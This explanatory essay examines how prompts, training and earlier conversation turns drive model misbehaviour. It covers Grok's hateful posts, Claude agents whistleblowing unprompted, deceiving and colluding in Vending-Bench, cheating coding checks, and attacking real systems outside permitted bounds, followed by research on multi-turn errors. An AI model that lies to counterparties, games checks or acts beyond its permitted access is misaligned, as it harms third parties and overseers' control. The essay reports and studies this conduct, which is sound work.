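xAI blamed a faulty system prompt and not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Its first statement, on 8 July, had been less definite about this, since it said that users' reports would help xAI update the model "where training could be improved". The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". That puts part of the blame on provocative users, but a model's eagerness to please also comes largely from its training. Musk had already found fault with training data, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* reports. Musk called the data behind other AI models "garbage" and planned to retrain Grok on "politically incorrect, but nonetheless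 factually true" statements.

Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who once worked at Twitter, thought a change in training was the more likely cause of Grok's "MechaHitler" episode. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he argued that a developer who wanted to prevent hateful replies would do it in post-training or with a separate hate-speech detector. He compared relying on one line of a prompt to attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, took the opposite view, telling Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

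Messing spoke before xAI published its findings and was commenting on a different line of the prompt. Over the previous weekend, xAI had told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on the night of 8 July but, according to The Decoder, later restored it in a revised prompt with a demand for "empirical evidence", so it evidently didn't consider the line the main cause.

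xAI deleted that line on the night of 8 July. The Decoder reports that xAI later restored it in a revised prompt, with a demand for "empirical evidence". So xAI evidently didn't consider the line the main cause.

The timing supports xAI's account, because the posts appeared within hours of the code update and a slow drift in the training data wouldn't produce such a sudden change. Musk's explanation covers the replies to provocative questions, but observers also saw antisemitic comments that nobody had clearly prompted.

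But xAI gave no figures from its ablations, so outsiders can't tell whether removing the three lines stopped the hateful replies or only made them rarer, or whether one line would have been enough to cause them. Outsiders can't tell from Grok's later behaviour either, because Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July.

If the hateful replies stopped whenever engineers deleted the three lines, that would show that Grok needed those lines to produce them, but its training could still be partly to blame. A different model might have followed the same lines by being blunt and funny. How a model interprets "just like a human" depends on its training, and Mahadevan noted that xAI trained Grok partly on posts from X. To show that Grok's particular training wasn't to blame, xAI would have to give the same prompt and threads to other models and get similar replies.

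Grok posted its own explanation, saying that Musk's "recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters". This is very weak evidence, since a model has no access to the history of its software beyond what its training and context contain.

The posts later affected Grok through web search. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI said that Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the internet, and the results included the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI also said that when asked what it thought, Grok searched for the opinions of Musk or xAI. The company added instructions not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity and to answer from independent analysis. The meme entered the context through search results, but the tendency to search for Musk's views presumably came from training or from other instructions.

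### A narrow instruction that spread

Two months earlier, Grok had answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with comments on "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim. When one user asked whether a report of a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate, the reply never mentioned baseball. According to Czopek, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. This explanation is more convincing than the one xAI gave in July, because it is hard to see how training alone would suddenly insert South African politics into an answer about a pitcher's pay. It is less clear why the instruction affected unrelated answers, since xAI's description doesn't include its wording. A system prompt stays in the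 context whatever the user asks about, so a forceful line on one topic can affect answers on others. But the line may also have been so broad that Grok was following it exactly.

### What an incident report leaves out

Investigators start with the outputs that alarmed people and work back to a cause. They rarely report how often the same prompt produced harmless outputs. Screenshots preserved Grok's worst replies, but they don't show what share of its replies were hateful on 8 July or a week earlier.

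A problem that affects a small share of replies can be obvious to the public and still be missed in testing. Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 replies a day, and a new instruction raises the rate of hateful replies from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The number of hateful replies rises from 10 to 100 a day, and the chatbot seems to the public to have changed completely. Yet an engineer who tested the new prompt on 100 typical posts would have a 90% chance of seeing no hateful replies.

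A more efficient test is to rerun the threads that went wrong with and without the suspect line, as long as the earlier posts and search results stay the same. Repeating the test on a second model shows how much the effect depends on training.

### Agents told to act boldly

An agent is a model that can use tools such as email or a command line, so it can act on a vague instruction before anyone reads its answer. Anthropic's May 2025 system card (a published safety report) for Claude Opus 4 describes such a case. Testers put the model in simulated scenarios where its users were doing something flagrantly wrong, gave it a command line, and included wording such as "take initiative" or "act boldly" in the system prompt. The model frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

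In one scenario, Opus 4 worked for a pharmaceutical company. Its system prompt urged it to "act boldly in service of your values" and follow its conscience even when that conflicted with routine procedures. When a user asked a simple, loosely related question, Opus 4 found evidence of fraud in a clinical trial and emailed US regulators and a news organisation before the user could intervene.

That email is a fair reading of the instruction, so the wording probably mattered. But Anthropic also saw similar, somewhat less extreme actions with subtler prompts, and it gave no rates for either kind of prompt, so we don't know how much the wording mattered. Anthropic thought such whistleblowing might be appropriate in principle but could go wrong if the agent had incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with instructions of this kind.

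The system card compares how often four models took surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. In 414 automated test conversations per model, a classifier counted 58 such actions for Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations started from the same list of scenarios, which suggests that training matters too. But the automated tester adapted to each model's replies, and the gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 is small enough to be chance.

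Anthropic had stronger evidence about training from another test, in which the system prompt asked the model to help a medical app sell sham products. Early versions of Opus 4 complied almost every time. Anthropic then discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts, though it doesn't think this was the sole cause. After several changes to the training, the final version complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. The developers of such an app would be to blame for the prompt, but training determined whether the model went along with it.

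Training can make a model act on instructions that nobody has given it. When an early version of Opus 4 was asked "How are you?" in an unusual reasoning format, it wrote a reminder to protect the interests of Jones Foods, a company from one of Anthropic's fictional test scenarios. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 published transcripts of that test in the pretraining data. The transcripts lacked the system prompts that explained the fiction.

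### Businesses told to maximise profit

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. The model is scored on its final bank balance, and the system prompt instructs it to "do whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs described Opus 4.6 as "highly motivated to win", according to Inc. Opus 4.6 colluded on prices and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds.

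On a slide from a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs advises designers to create incentives but not to "force the model into some behavior". The quoted instruction doesn't order the model to lie, but a reader could easily take "whatever it takes" as permission. The prompt in the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, added more pressure by threatening to shut down agents that made less money than their rivals, according to *Andon Labs*, a page in an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An honest agent should arguably stay honest under pressure, so the prompt is a fair test of behaviour under that pressure. It doesn't test how the model behaves otherwise, and the model might have dealt honestly if the prompt had asked for a reasonable profit.

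Later Claude models behaved differently on the same benchmark, and if the prompt stayed the same, these differences come from training. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and found no deception. It also made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found deception again in the next model, Fable 5, which told a supplier about a cheaper rival quote that didn't exist. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on its supplies. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 in the competitive version while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

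None of these reports compares one model under two prompts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* used milder wording, asking Claude to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, but it involved an older model, Sonnet 3.7, in a real shop. A controlled comparison does exist for a different kind of misconduct, cheating on coding tasks to pass the checks. *Claude Opus 4.6*, from the same online summary, gives the rates with and without an instruction not to cheat:

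| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |

The instruction lowered the rate by 7.5 points in the older model and by 17.5 in the newer one. Changing the prompt therefore helped, but how much depended on the model, and even with the better combination of prompt and model, the rate was still one in five attempts.

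### A false statement about internet access

In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's computers. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search.

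Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) mainly blamed the set-up. The company said the prompt described the environment as a simulation, so the models "arguably reasonably" assumed real systems were part of it. It suggested that telling the models they had internet access might have changed their behaviour, and that clearly stating which systems were off limits would probably have kept them off the internet.

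Anthropic withdrew much of this defence in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness in pursuing the task. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged about 1% of them that way.

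Anthropic then replayed parts of the transcripts with changes to the context:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger hints that the systems were real | No significant change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the target was on the public internet | Never uploaded by the original route; 22% of runs looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted systems, just before its next action | 90% of runs stopped |
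| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 40% of runs stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | 67% engaged the target, against 69% without it |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target that access was not permitted | 23% engaged the target |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's message prohibiting access | None engaged the target |

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, apparently because it assumed it had permission, so the false statement can't be the whole explanation. The lack of limits seems to have mattered more in that case, since an explicit prohibition stopped the model every time.

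The third model, an internal research model, had stopped its attack on its own after recognising a real company, which Anthropic took in July as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of runs, so the original run had made it look more cautious than it was. Other reruns showed that instructions could help. When Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its original target.

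These replays begin partway through, so the model's earlier actions remain in the context and may make it more likely to continue. Anthropic describes no replay that starts from the beginning with only the false sentence corrected, so how much that sentence contributed is still unknown.

The evidence on training is more direct. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also compared the finished Mythos 5 with a version that split off halfway through training and received more tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries. Scored from 1 to 10 on how biased their reasoning was, with higher scores meaning more bias, the finished model averaged about 4.1 and the other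 version 2.8. Anthropic had left some early tasks of this kind out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it worried they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. It found no single root cause and has commissioned METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents.

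## Whether a model is misled by its own earlier answers

Anthropic's replays of the break-ins couldn't show how much the models' earlier actions influenced them to continue, but this kind of influence is easier to test on ordinary tasks. Researchers can give a model the same request in one message or split across several and compare the results, or delete its earlier answers and see whether the next one improves.

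### One request spread over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete requests from existing benchmarks into pieces. The paper is the source of the Lost in Conversation benchmark, on which Liu and colleagues later tested their mediator. It won a best paper award at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*.

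One of the requests is a maths problem about how long a boy named Jay needs to accumulate 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. In later messages, the user mentions his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

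A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers reviewed and edited every one by hand. GPT-4o-mini played the user, with access to all the pieces. It revealed at most one per message, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation, so it could answer a clarifying question with the relevant detail. Nobody told the assistant that more details would follow. A conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal, and the assistant's best attempt counted as its score. This scoring favours the split version, since a model that receives the whole request in one message has only one attempt.

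Laban and colleagues compared three conditions: the original request, the pieces joined as a bulleted list in a single message, and the pieces spread over several turns. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task and ran every request ten times in each condition, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. The scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, show the usual result:

| Task | Original request | Pieces joined in one message | Pieces over several turns |
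|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying databases | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Solving maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

GPT-4.1 kept an average of 62% of its original score across the six tasks when the request was split across several messages. The average for all 15 models was 61%. Joining the pieces in one message preserved 95.1% of the score, so the rewording did little harm, except in some of the smaller models. Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores.

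In a further test with 31 complicated requests, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much worse even when the user split each request into just two messages. But splitting did no harm when the two models translated ten German sentences, two per turn. Each new pair of sentences leaves the earlier translation unchanged, whereas the news about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. The trouble therefore seems to come from having to revise an answer rather than from the number of turns.

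### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times, which let them separate how well a model does on a good run from how much its runs differ. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a request's scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, and they average both over all requests.

The worked example has ten pass-or-fail requests, each run ten times. The model averages 90 with complete requests and 60 with split ones. The table shows three ways this drop could happen.

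| What the model solves | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: nine requests on every run, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Split: six on every run, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Split: three on 6 runs in 10, six on 7 runs in 10, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Split: three on every run, five on 6 runs in 10, two never | 60 | 80 | 50 |

The paper reports 60 for the last unreliability figure, but its definition gives 50, because only five of the ten requests have mixed results.

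In the real data, splitting the requests lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90th percentile score fell from 83 to 71, and its 10th percentile score fell from 70 to 20. Laban and colleagues conclude that models in a long exchange mostly become less reliable rather than less able.

However, the two measures can miss large changes on pass-or-fail tasks. With ten runs and the usual percentile calculation, any request that a model solves between two and eight times scores 100 on both aptitude and unreliability. If the model went from eight successes to two, its average would drop from 80 to 20, but neither measure would change. The small loss of aptitude means that a good answer was still possible in most conversations, but it could have become much less likely.

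### What goes wrong during the conversation

Laban and colleagues searched the conversations for causes and found four, one of which is that models answer too soon. On the code and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.

Models also add new material to their old attempts. On the four tasks where the researchers measured length, the last attempts in conversations that split up the request were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete request. Even the correct programs were 27% longer (850 characters instead of 668), which suggests that they still contained code from earlier guesses.

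Models tend to lose details from the middle of a conversation. In the summarising task, the user supplied new documents at every turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations in the models' summaries were to the newest documents, 13% to documents from the first turn, and 8% each to documents from the second and third turns.

The fourth cause is long replies. On five of the six tasks, models did better in the conversations where their replies were shortest. Laban and colleagues suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later mistakes for things the user asked for. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies 33% longer than the other models' replies, and their performance dropped about as much.

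All of this evidence is correlational, but some of the comparisons control for difficulty better than others. Laban and colleagues compared short and long replies by the same model to the same request, so differences in difficulty can't explain that result. But they pooled different requests to compare early and late answers, and requests that invite a hasty guess may be harder.

### Fixes that leave the old answers in place

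If the model were only forgetting what the user had said, reminders should help. Laban and colleagues tried two kinds. In one, every message repeated all the earlier pieces of the request before adding a new one. In the other, the conversation ran as before, and a final message restated the whole request. The scores are averages over code, database, function-call and maths tasks.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
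|---|---|---|
| Original request | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Pieces joined in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| The same, with every message repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| The same, with a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating everything recovered 31% of GPT-4o-mini's loss and 18% of GPT-4o's. The recap recovered more, but a real product couldn't use it in this form because there is no way to tell in advance which message will be the last.

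Lowering the temperature hardly helped with split requests either. Setting it to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with complete requests, but unreliability with split requests was still 29.7 even when the simulated user also ran at zero, because small early differences spread from turn to turn. In another test, a sentence in the system prompt told GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification. This raised the average by one point.

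### Missing information or misleading answers

These results are a good test of the intent account. By the last turn the model has every piece of the request. When the same pieces arrive in a single message, it does almost as well as with the original request, so missing information can't be the whole cause.

A defender of the intent account could reply that the simulated user is unnaturally passive. After a wrong answer, it gives the next detail without comment. Laban and colleagues (2026) note in the conference version of their paper that it rarely corrected the assistant. People usually object to a bad answer, so a model might reasonably take silence as approval and treat each new detail as a small addition to an accepted draft. The model would then have all the facts but still misjudge what the user wanted done with them. Liu and colleagues' mediator had a rule against inferring approval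 from silence.

The recap condition largely answers the reply. In the final message, the user tells the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, lists every requirement and asks it to try again. Yet GPT-4o scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the same list with no prior conversation, and about half of the loss remained in both models. The most obvious remaining difference is that the old answers are still in the context. Objecting immediately to the first wrong guess might still work better than one correction at the end, but the experiment doesn't test that.

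### Retests on newer models

The original study tested models from 2025 or earlier. In February 2026 Laban's team reran the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average fall shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some of these models lost only 10% to 20% when writing Python. The Decoder describes the 33% as measured against the joined pieces, while the 39% was measured against the original requests, so the improvement may be slightly larger or smaller than it looks.

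Laban also suspected that real conversations go worse than simulated ones because people change their minds. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) supports this with the finding that frontier models confuse what a user has mentioned with what still applies, so they may keep following a requirement after the user has dropped it.

The largest later study, Handa and Azad's *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), found a smaller loss on a different kind of task. Handa and Azad split 750 questions that require several facts and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, in 1.5 million simulated conversations. Without access to documents, the models' average score fell 17%, from 23.0 to 19.0. When a search system supplied documents at each turn, using everything the user had said so far as the query, the average loss was 11.7%, and variation between runs rose by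 47%. In some of these systems, much of the loss occurred before any conversation, because the reworded question was a worse search query. The answers were also short facts, which leave a model little earlier work to build on, and Laban and colleagues had expected such tasks to suffer less.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores in *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents in conversation. It completed 74.7% of opening requests and 68.6% of second follow-ups. The researchers caution that this drop doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone, partly because the model that graded the follow-ups couldn't see tool results from earlier in the dialogue.

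### Deleting earlier answers from real conversations

None of these experiments removes the model's earlier answers, which are the suspected cause. Huang, Choshen and colleagues, a different group from the one behind AM-Bench, removed them in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026). They use the term "context pollution" for errors, fabrications and habits of style that spread from a model's earlier responses into later ones. The simplest remedy is "assistant omission", which removes the assistant's answers from the context and keeps the user's messages.

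The researchers took 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds from two public collections, covering topics such as coding, maths, business and creative writing. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, wrote a reply at each round with the full history and with four reduced versions. GPT-5 then compared each reduced-context reply with the full-history reply for quality and staying on topic. The table shows how many models did about as well or better with the reduced context.

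| What the model received | Staying on topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| All the user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each answer | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Only the latest exchange and the new message | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All the user's messages and none of the answers | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Only the new message | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"About as well" is a generous standard, since it allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the confidence intervals. Still, summaries often worked better than the full history, and they made replies about 25% shorter, partly because the models no longer went back over their old answers. Keeping summaries or only the latest exchange also used about an eighth as much text as keeping the full history.

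So little history is enough partly because people often change the subject. A language model classified 36.4% of the users' messages as new requests that made sense without the earlier conversation. Many follow-ups also contain enough detail for a model to answer them from the user's messages alone.

In one of the conversations, a user asked at the second turn for code to cluster data with UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data as a two-dimensional map. Three turns later, the user wrote "use t-SNE instead", referring to another method for the same job. When its earlier code was in the context, the model copied the Jaccard metric, a setting from the UMAP version, into the t-SNE version, which caused a bug. It wrote the t-SNE version correctly without the earlier code. The model didn't need that code, since it could still see from the user's messages what the new version was for.

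To estimate how common such cases are, Huang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies. It flagged 14.3% of them, across 59 of 150 conversations. In the most common type, with 39 cases, the reply kept to an earlier answer's task or assumptions despite a new instruction. Another 30 replies carried over unsuitable code, and 27 repeated an invented fact.

The researchers then replaced the earlier answers in these 96 cases with unrelated text of the same length, and the checker found no pollution in any of the new replies. This suggests that length alone is an unlikely cause. But we would expect fewer errors anyway, because a model can't copy a mistake that has been removed, and some of the flagged errors might have vanished on a simple rerun. In one rerun, GPT-5.2 apologised for "my earlier replies", which it called unrelated garbage text. It had mistaken the filler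 for its own work, as we would expect from the character account.

Another limitation of the main experiment is that the earlier answers came from the public collections, so other models had usually written them. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own answers instead, omitting them often worked about as well as keeping them. On the split maths problems from Laban and colleagues, omitting the answers recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the cases where this helped, the model had earlier invented a detail or concluded that the problem was impossible, and had then stuck with it.

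### A few answers do most of the harm

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded split conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, then replayed the same user messages with each earlier answer replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations, the final score rose by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100, which suggests that old answers are not harmful in general. In a smaller sample, a short placeholder and one as long as the original answer had almost the same effect, 6.9 and 6.8 points, which again makes length an unlikely cause.

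The researchers next replaced one answer at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final result, although most replacements changed nothing. On the pass-or-fail tasks, 48.4% of the failed conversations could succeed with one answer replaced.

These percentages cover only selected failures, and each conversation had about six chances for a helpful replacement to be found. Some improvements would also have happened by luck. Li and colleagues checked this by replaying some of Qwen3-14B's conversations unchanged, and the edited versions still did better on average. They didn't run that check on the newer commercial models.

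*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports similar results from a more fine-grained test, which removed 111 single passages from the assistant's side of 30 conversations and reran the last turn many times with and without each. On average, removing a passage made almost no difference. But for 16 passages, accuracy shifted by at least 25 points in one direction or the other, where chance alone would produce about nine such shifts. Some earlier text therefore substantially lowers accuracy, some substantially raises it, and most has little effect.

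### When deletion fails

*Agentic Context Management* also explains why omitting the assistant's earlier answers works in some conversations and fails in others. A turn is self-contained if the user's messages hold everything the model needs for a correct reply, and referential if the reply depends on something found only in the assistant's earlier answers. "Sharpen sentence 2" is referential because the sentence is in a draft the assistant wrote. In the UMAP example, the request for t-SNE was self-contained because the model needed only the user's messages to answer it.

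Laban and colleagues designed their split requests to be self-contained, so omission should work well on them. The researchers compared it with their own method, which tries to keep what is useful. A separate model, the analyser, first writes a specification of what the user wants, using only the user's messages. It then checks the assistant's work against the specification. If it finds a problem, the software discards the conversation and gives the assistant the specification, a restatement of the work that passed the check, and the user's latest message. The scores are for GPT-5-mini.

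| Task | Full history | Assistant omission | Rebuilt context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Code | 15.8 | 73.7 | 64.4 |
| Databases | 4.0 | 32.0 | 38.7 |
| Function calls | 34.8 | 82.6 | 61.3 |

Rebuilding the context raised the code score from 15.8% to 64.4%, but plain omission did even better, and the starting score was artificially low. The researchers chose requests that the model usually failed with the full history, and requests chosen this way tend to score better on a second try even if nothing changes. The samples were also small, with only about 20 to 25 requests per task, judging from the percentages. On a complete set of 100 code requests, with a different model, rebuilding the context raised the score from 83% to 92%. On all 107 database requests, it raised the score from 56.1% to 75.7%, while omission raised it to 69.2%. These gains are still substantial,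 and they are a better guide to what a developer could expect. The maths scores should be discounted further because in a related test 47% of the analyser's outputs already contained the answer.

Omission failed completely when an agent had to use tools. In a simulated telephone company's support service, where the agent runs diagnostic checks to find out what is wrong with a customer's phone, three models solved 68% to 79% of the cases with the full history and none with omission. The assistant's turns contained both the agent's comments and the results of the checks, so omission deleted both, and the agent kept running the same checks until it reached its step limit. The rebuilt context scored 58% to 72%, no better than the full history. The experiment doesn't show the effect of deleting only the comments.

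Ordinary chat lies between these extremes. In real conversations, omission helped with new requests and explicit feedback but hurt when people built on an earlier answer without saying so. As judge, GPT-5-mini preferred replies from the rebuilt context to those from omission 86% of the time. But in another check, three other judges preferred omission to a version of the rebuilt-context method on identical replies. Without tests that have right answers, it is hard to say which method is better for chat.

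### Why an auditor is misled too

The analyser doesn't see the assistant's answers in its first step, and the researchers found that this matters a great deal. They tested a version in which the analyser read the whole conversation when it wrote the specification, and the software added the analysis to the conversation instead of replacing the history.

| Who wrote the specification | Maths | Code | Databases |
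|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: full history, no analysis | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| An analyser that saw only the user's messages | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| An analyser that also saw the assistant's answers | 40% | 11% | 8% |

On maths and code, the assistant did worse with the fully informed auditor than with no auditor. In the guest-list example, suppose the assistant sorts by surname and the user then mentions that the doorman looks people up by first name. An auditor that has read the surname list might write "alphabetical by surname" into the specification. When it compares the list with that specification, it finds no conflict and returns the assistant's mistake as a confirmed requirement. Telling the auditor to rely only on what the user had stated didn't close the gap. Each score comes from a single run on a small set of requests, but the drop was large on all three tasks.

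The character account does not easily explain this finding, because the auditor is a separate reviewer with no earlier answers of its own to be consistent with. The other two accounts explain it more easily, because a worked-out answer makes one reading of the request more probable for any model that has it in context, whether or not that model wrote the answer.

### Summaries and fresh conversations

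Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one. They suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then pasting the result into the new chat. This removes the model's earlier answers and puts the whole request in one message, the condition in which models did best.

The trouble with the auditor suggests a change to this advice, because a model that writes the summary inside the old conversation can see its own wrong answers and may include them. On the full set of database requests, the researchers had a model summarize the history faithfully at each turn. Accuracy was 53.3% with one model call per turn and 47.7% with two, compared with 56.1% when they left the history unchanged. In 340 such summaries, the model never pointed out an error by the assistant. Accuracy was 63.6% when the researchers instead joined the user's own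 messages together. Users are therefore safer copying their own messages into the new chat, or at least checking the summary for requirements they never stated.

This is consistent with the good results that Huang and colleagues had with summaries. Most answers in everyday conversations contain no serious error for a summary to preserve, and a one-sentence summary has little room for the code or reasoning that causes trouble. When a request refers to an earlier draft, table or test result, the user also has to include that material. Software could decide automatically whether to keep the old answers. Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to do this at each turn, and it retained over 99% of the benefit of the full history, though it still used 87% of the tokens.

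Training can also reduce the problem. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), researchers trained small models to wait until they had the details, then answer as they would have answered a complete request. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on requests split across messages rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The model learned from its own correct answers, so it could already solve these problems but did so less often in conversation. The test set was small, and the training covered only requests that arrive in pieces, so it may not help when users change their minds.

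## Whether warnings, size or reasoning undo the pull of earlier errors

Deleting a model's earlier answers removes their errors, but it can also remove results the model still needs. A developer who has to keep the old text could warn the model about the errors, switch to a larger model, or let the model reason before it answers. Whether any of these works depends on how an error affects later steps.

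### The arithmetic of accumulating errors

If a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With an accuracy of p per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, according to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible.

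The AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same formula to argue, more pessimistically, that text written one token at a time must eventually go wrong. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate never changes, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error.

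Dropping the last assumption changes the result a great deal. Suppose a model on the right track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and a model that has gone wrong has a 20% chance of repairing the damage. In the long run, it will be on the right track 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01) = 95% of the time, and making the task longer doesn't lower that figure. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is still 37%, but that matters much less when it can repair its mistakes.

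Models do recover from some errors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, planted an error in one step, removed everything after that step and had the model continue. The model corrected the error in 27% of continuations and reached the right answer without correcting it in another 45%. In the remaining 28%, the error led to a wrong answer.

On the other hand, the formula is too optimistic if one error makes the next more likely. Suppose the error rate is 1% until the first mistake and 10% from then on. The chance of a flawless 100-step run is still 37%, because nothing changes before the first mistake. But the expected number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 4.3. To detect this effect, researchers have to measure a model's accuracy after it has made errors, since the effect doesn't change the share of flawless runs.

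### Errors in a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task for this purpose that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt lists 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In the basic version, the user sends one word per turn, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with only the total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the model should reply 88 after the first word and 57 after the second.

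All the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, reached turn 15 without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if the previous total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just one old mistake counted repeatedly.

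The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them were wrong. If all the earlier totals are correct, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. The context at turn 100 is equally long whatever the share of wrong totals, so any further drop as that share rises must come from the errors.

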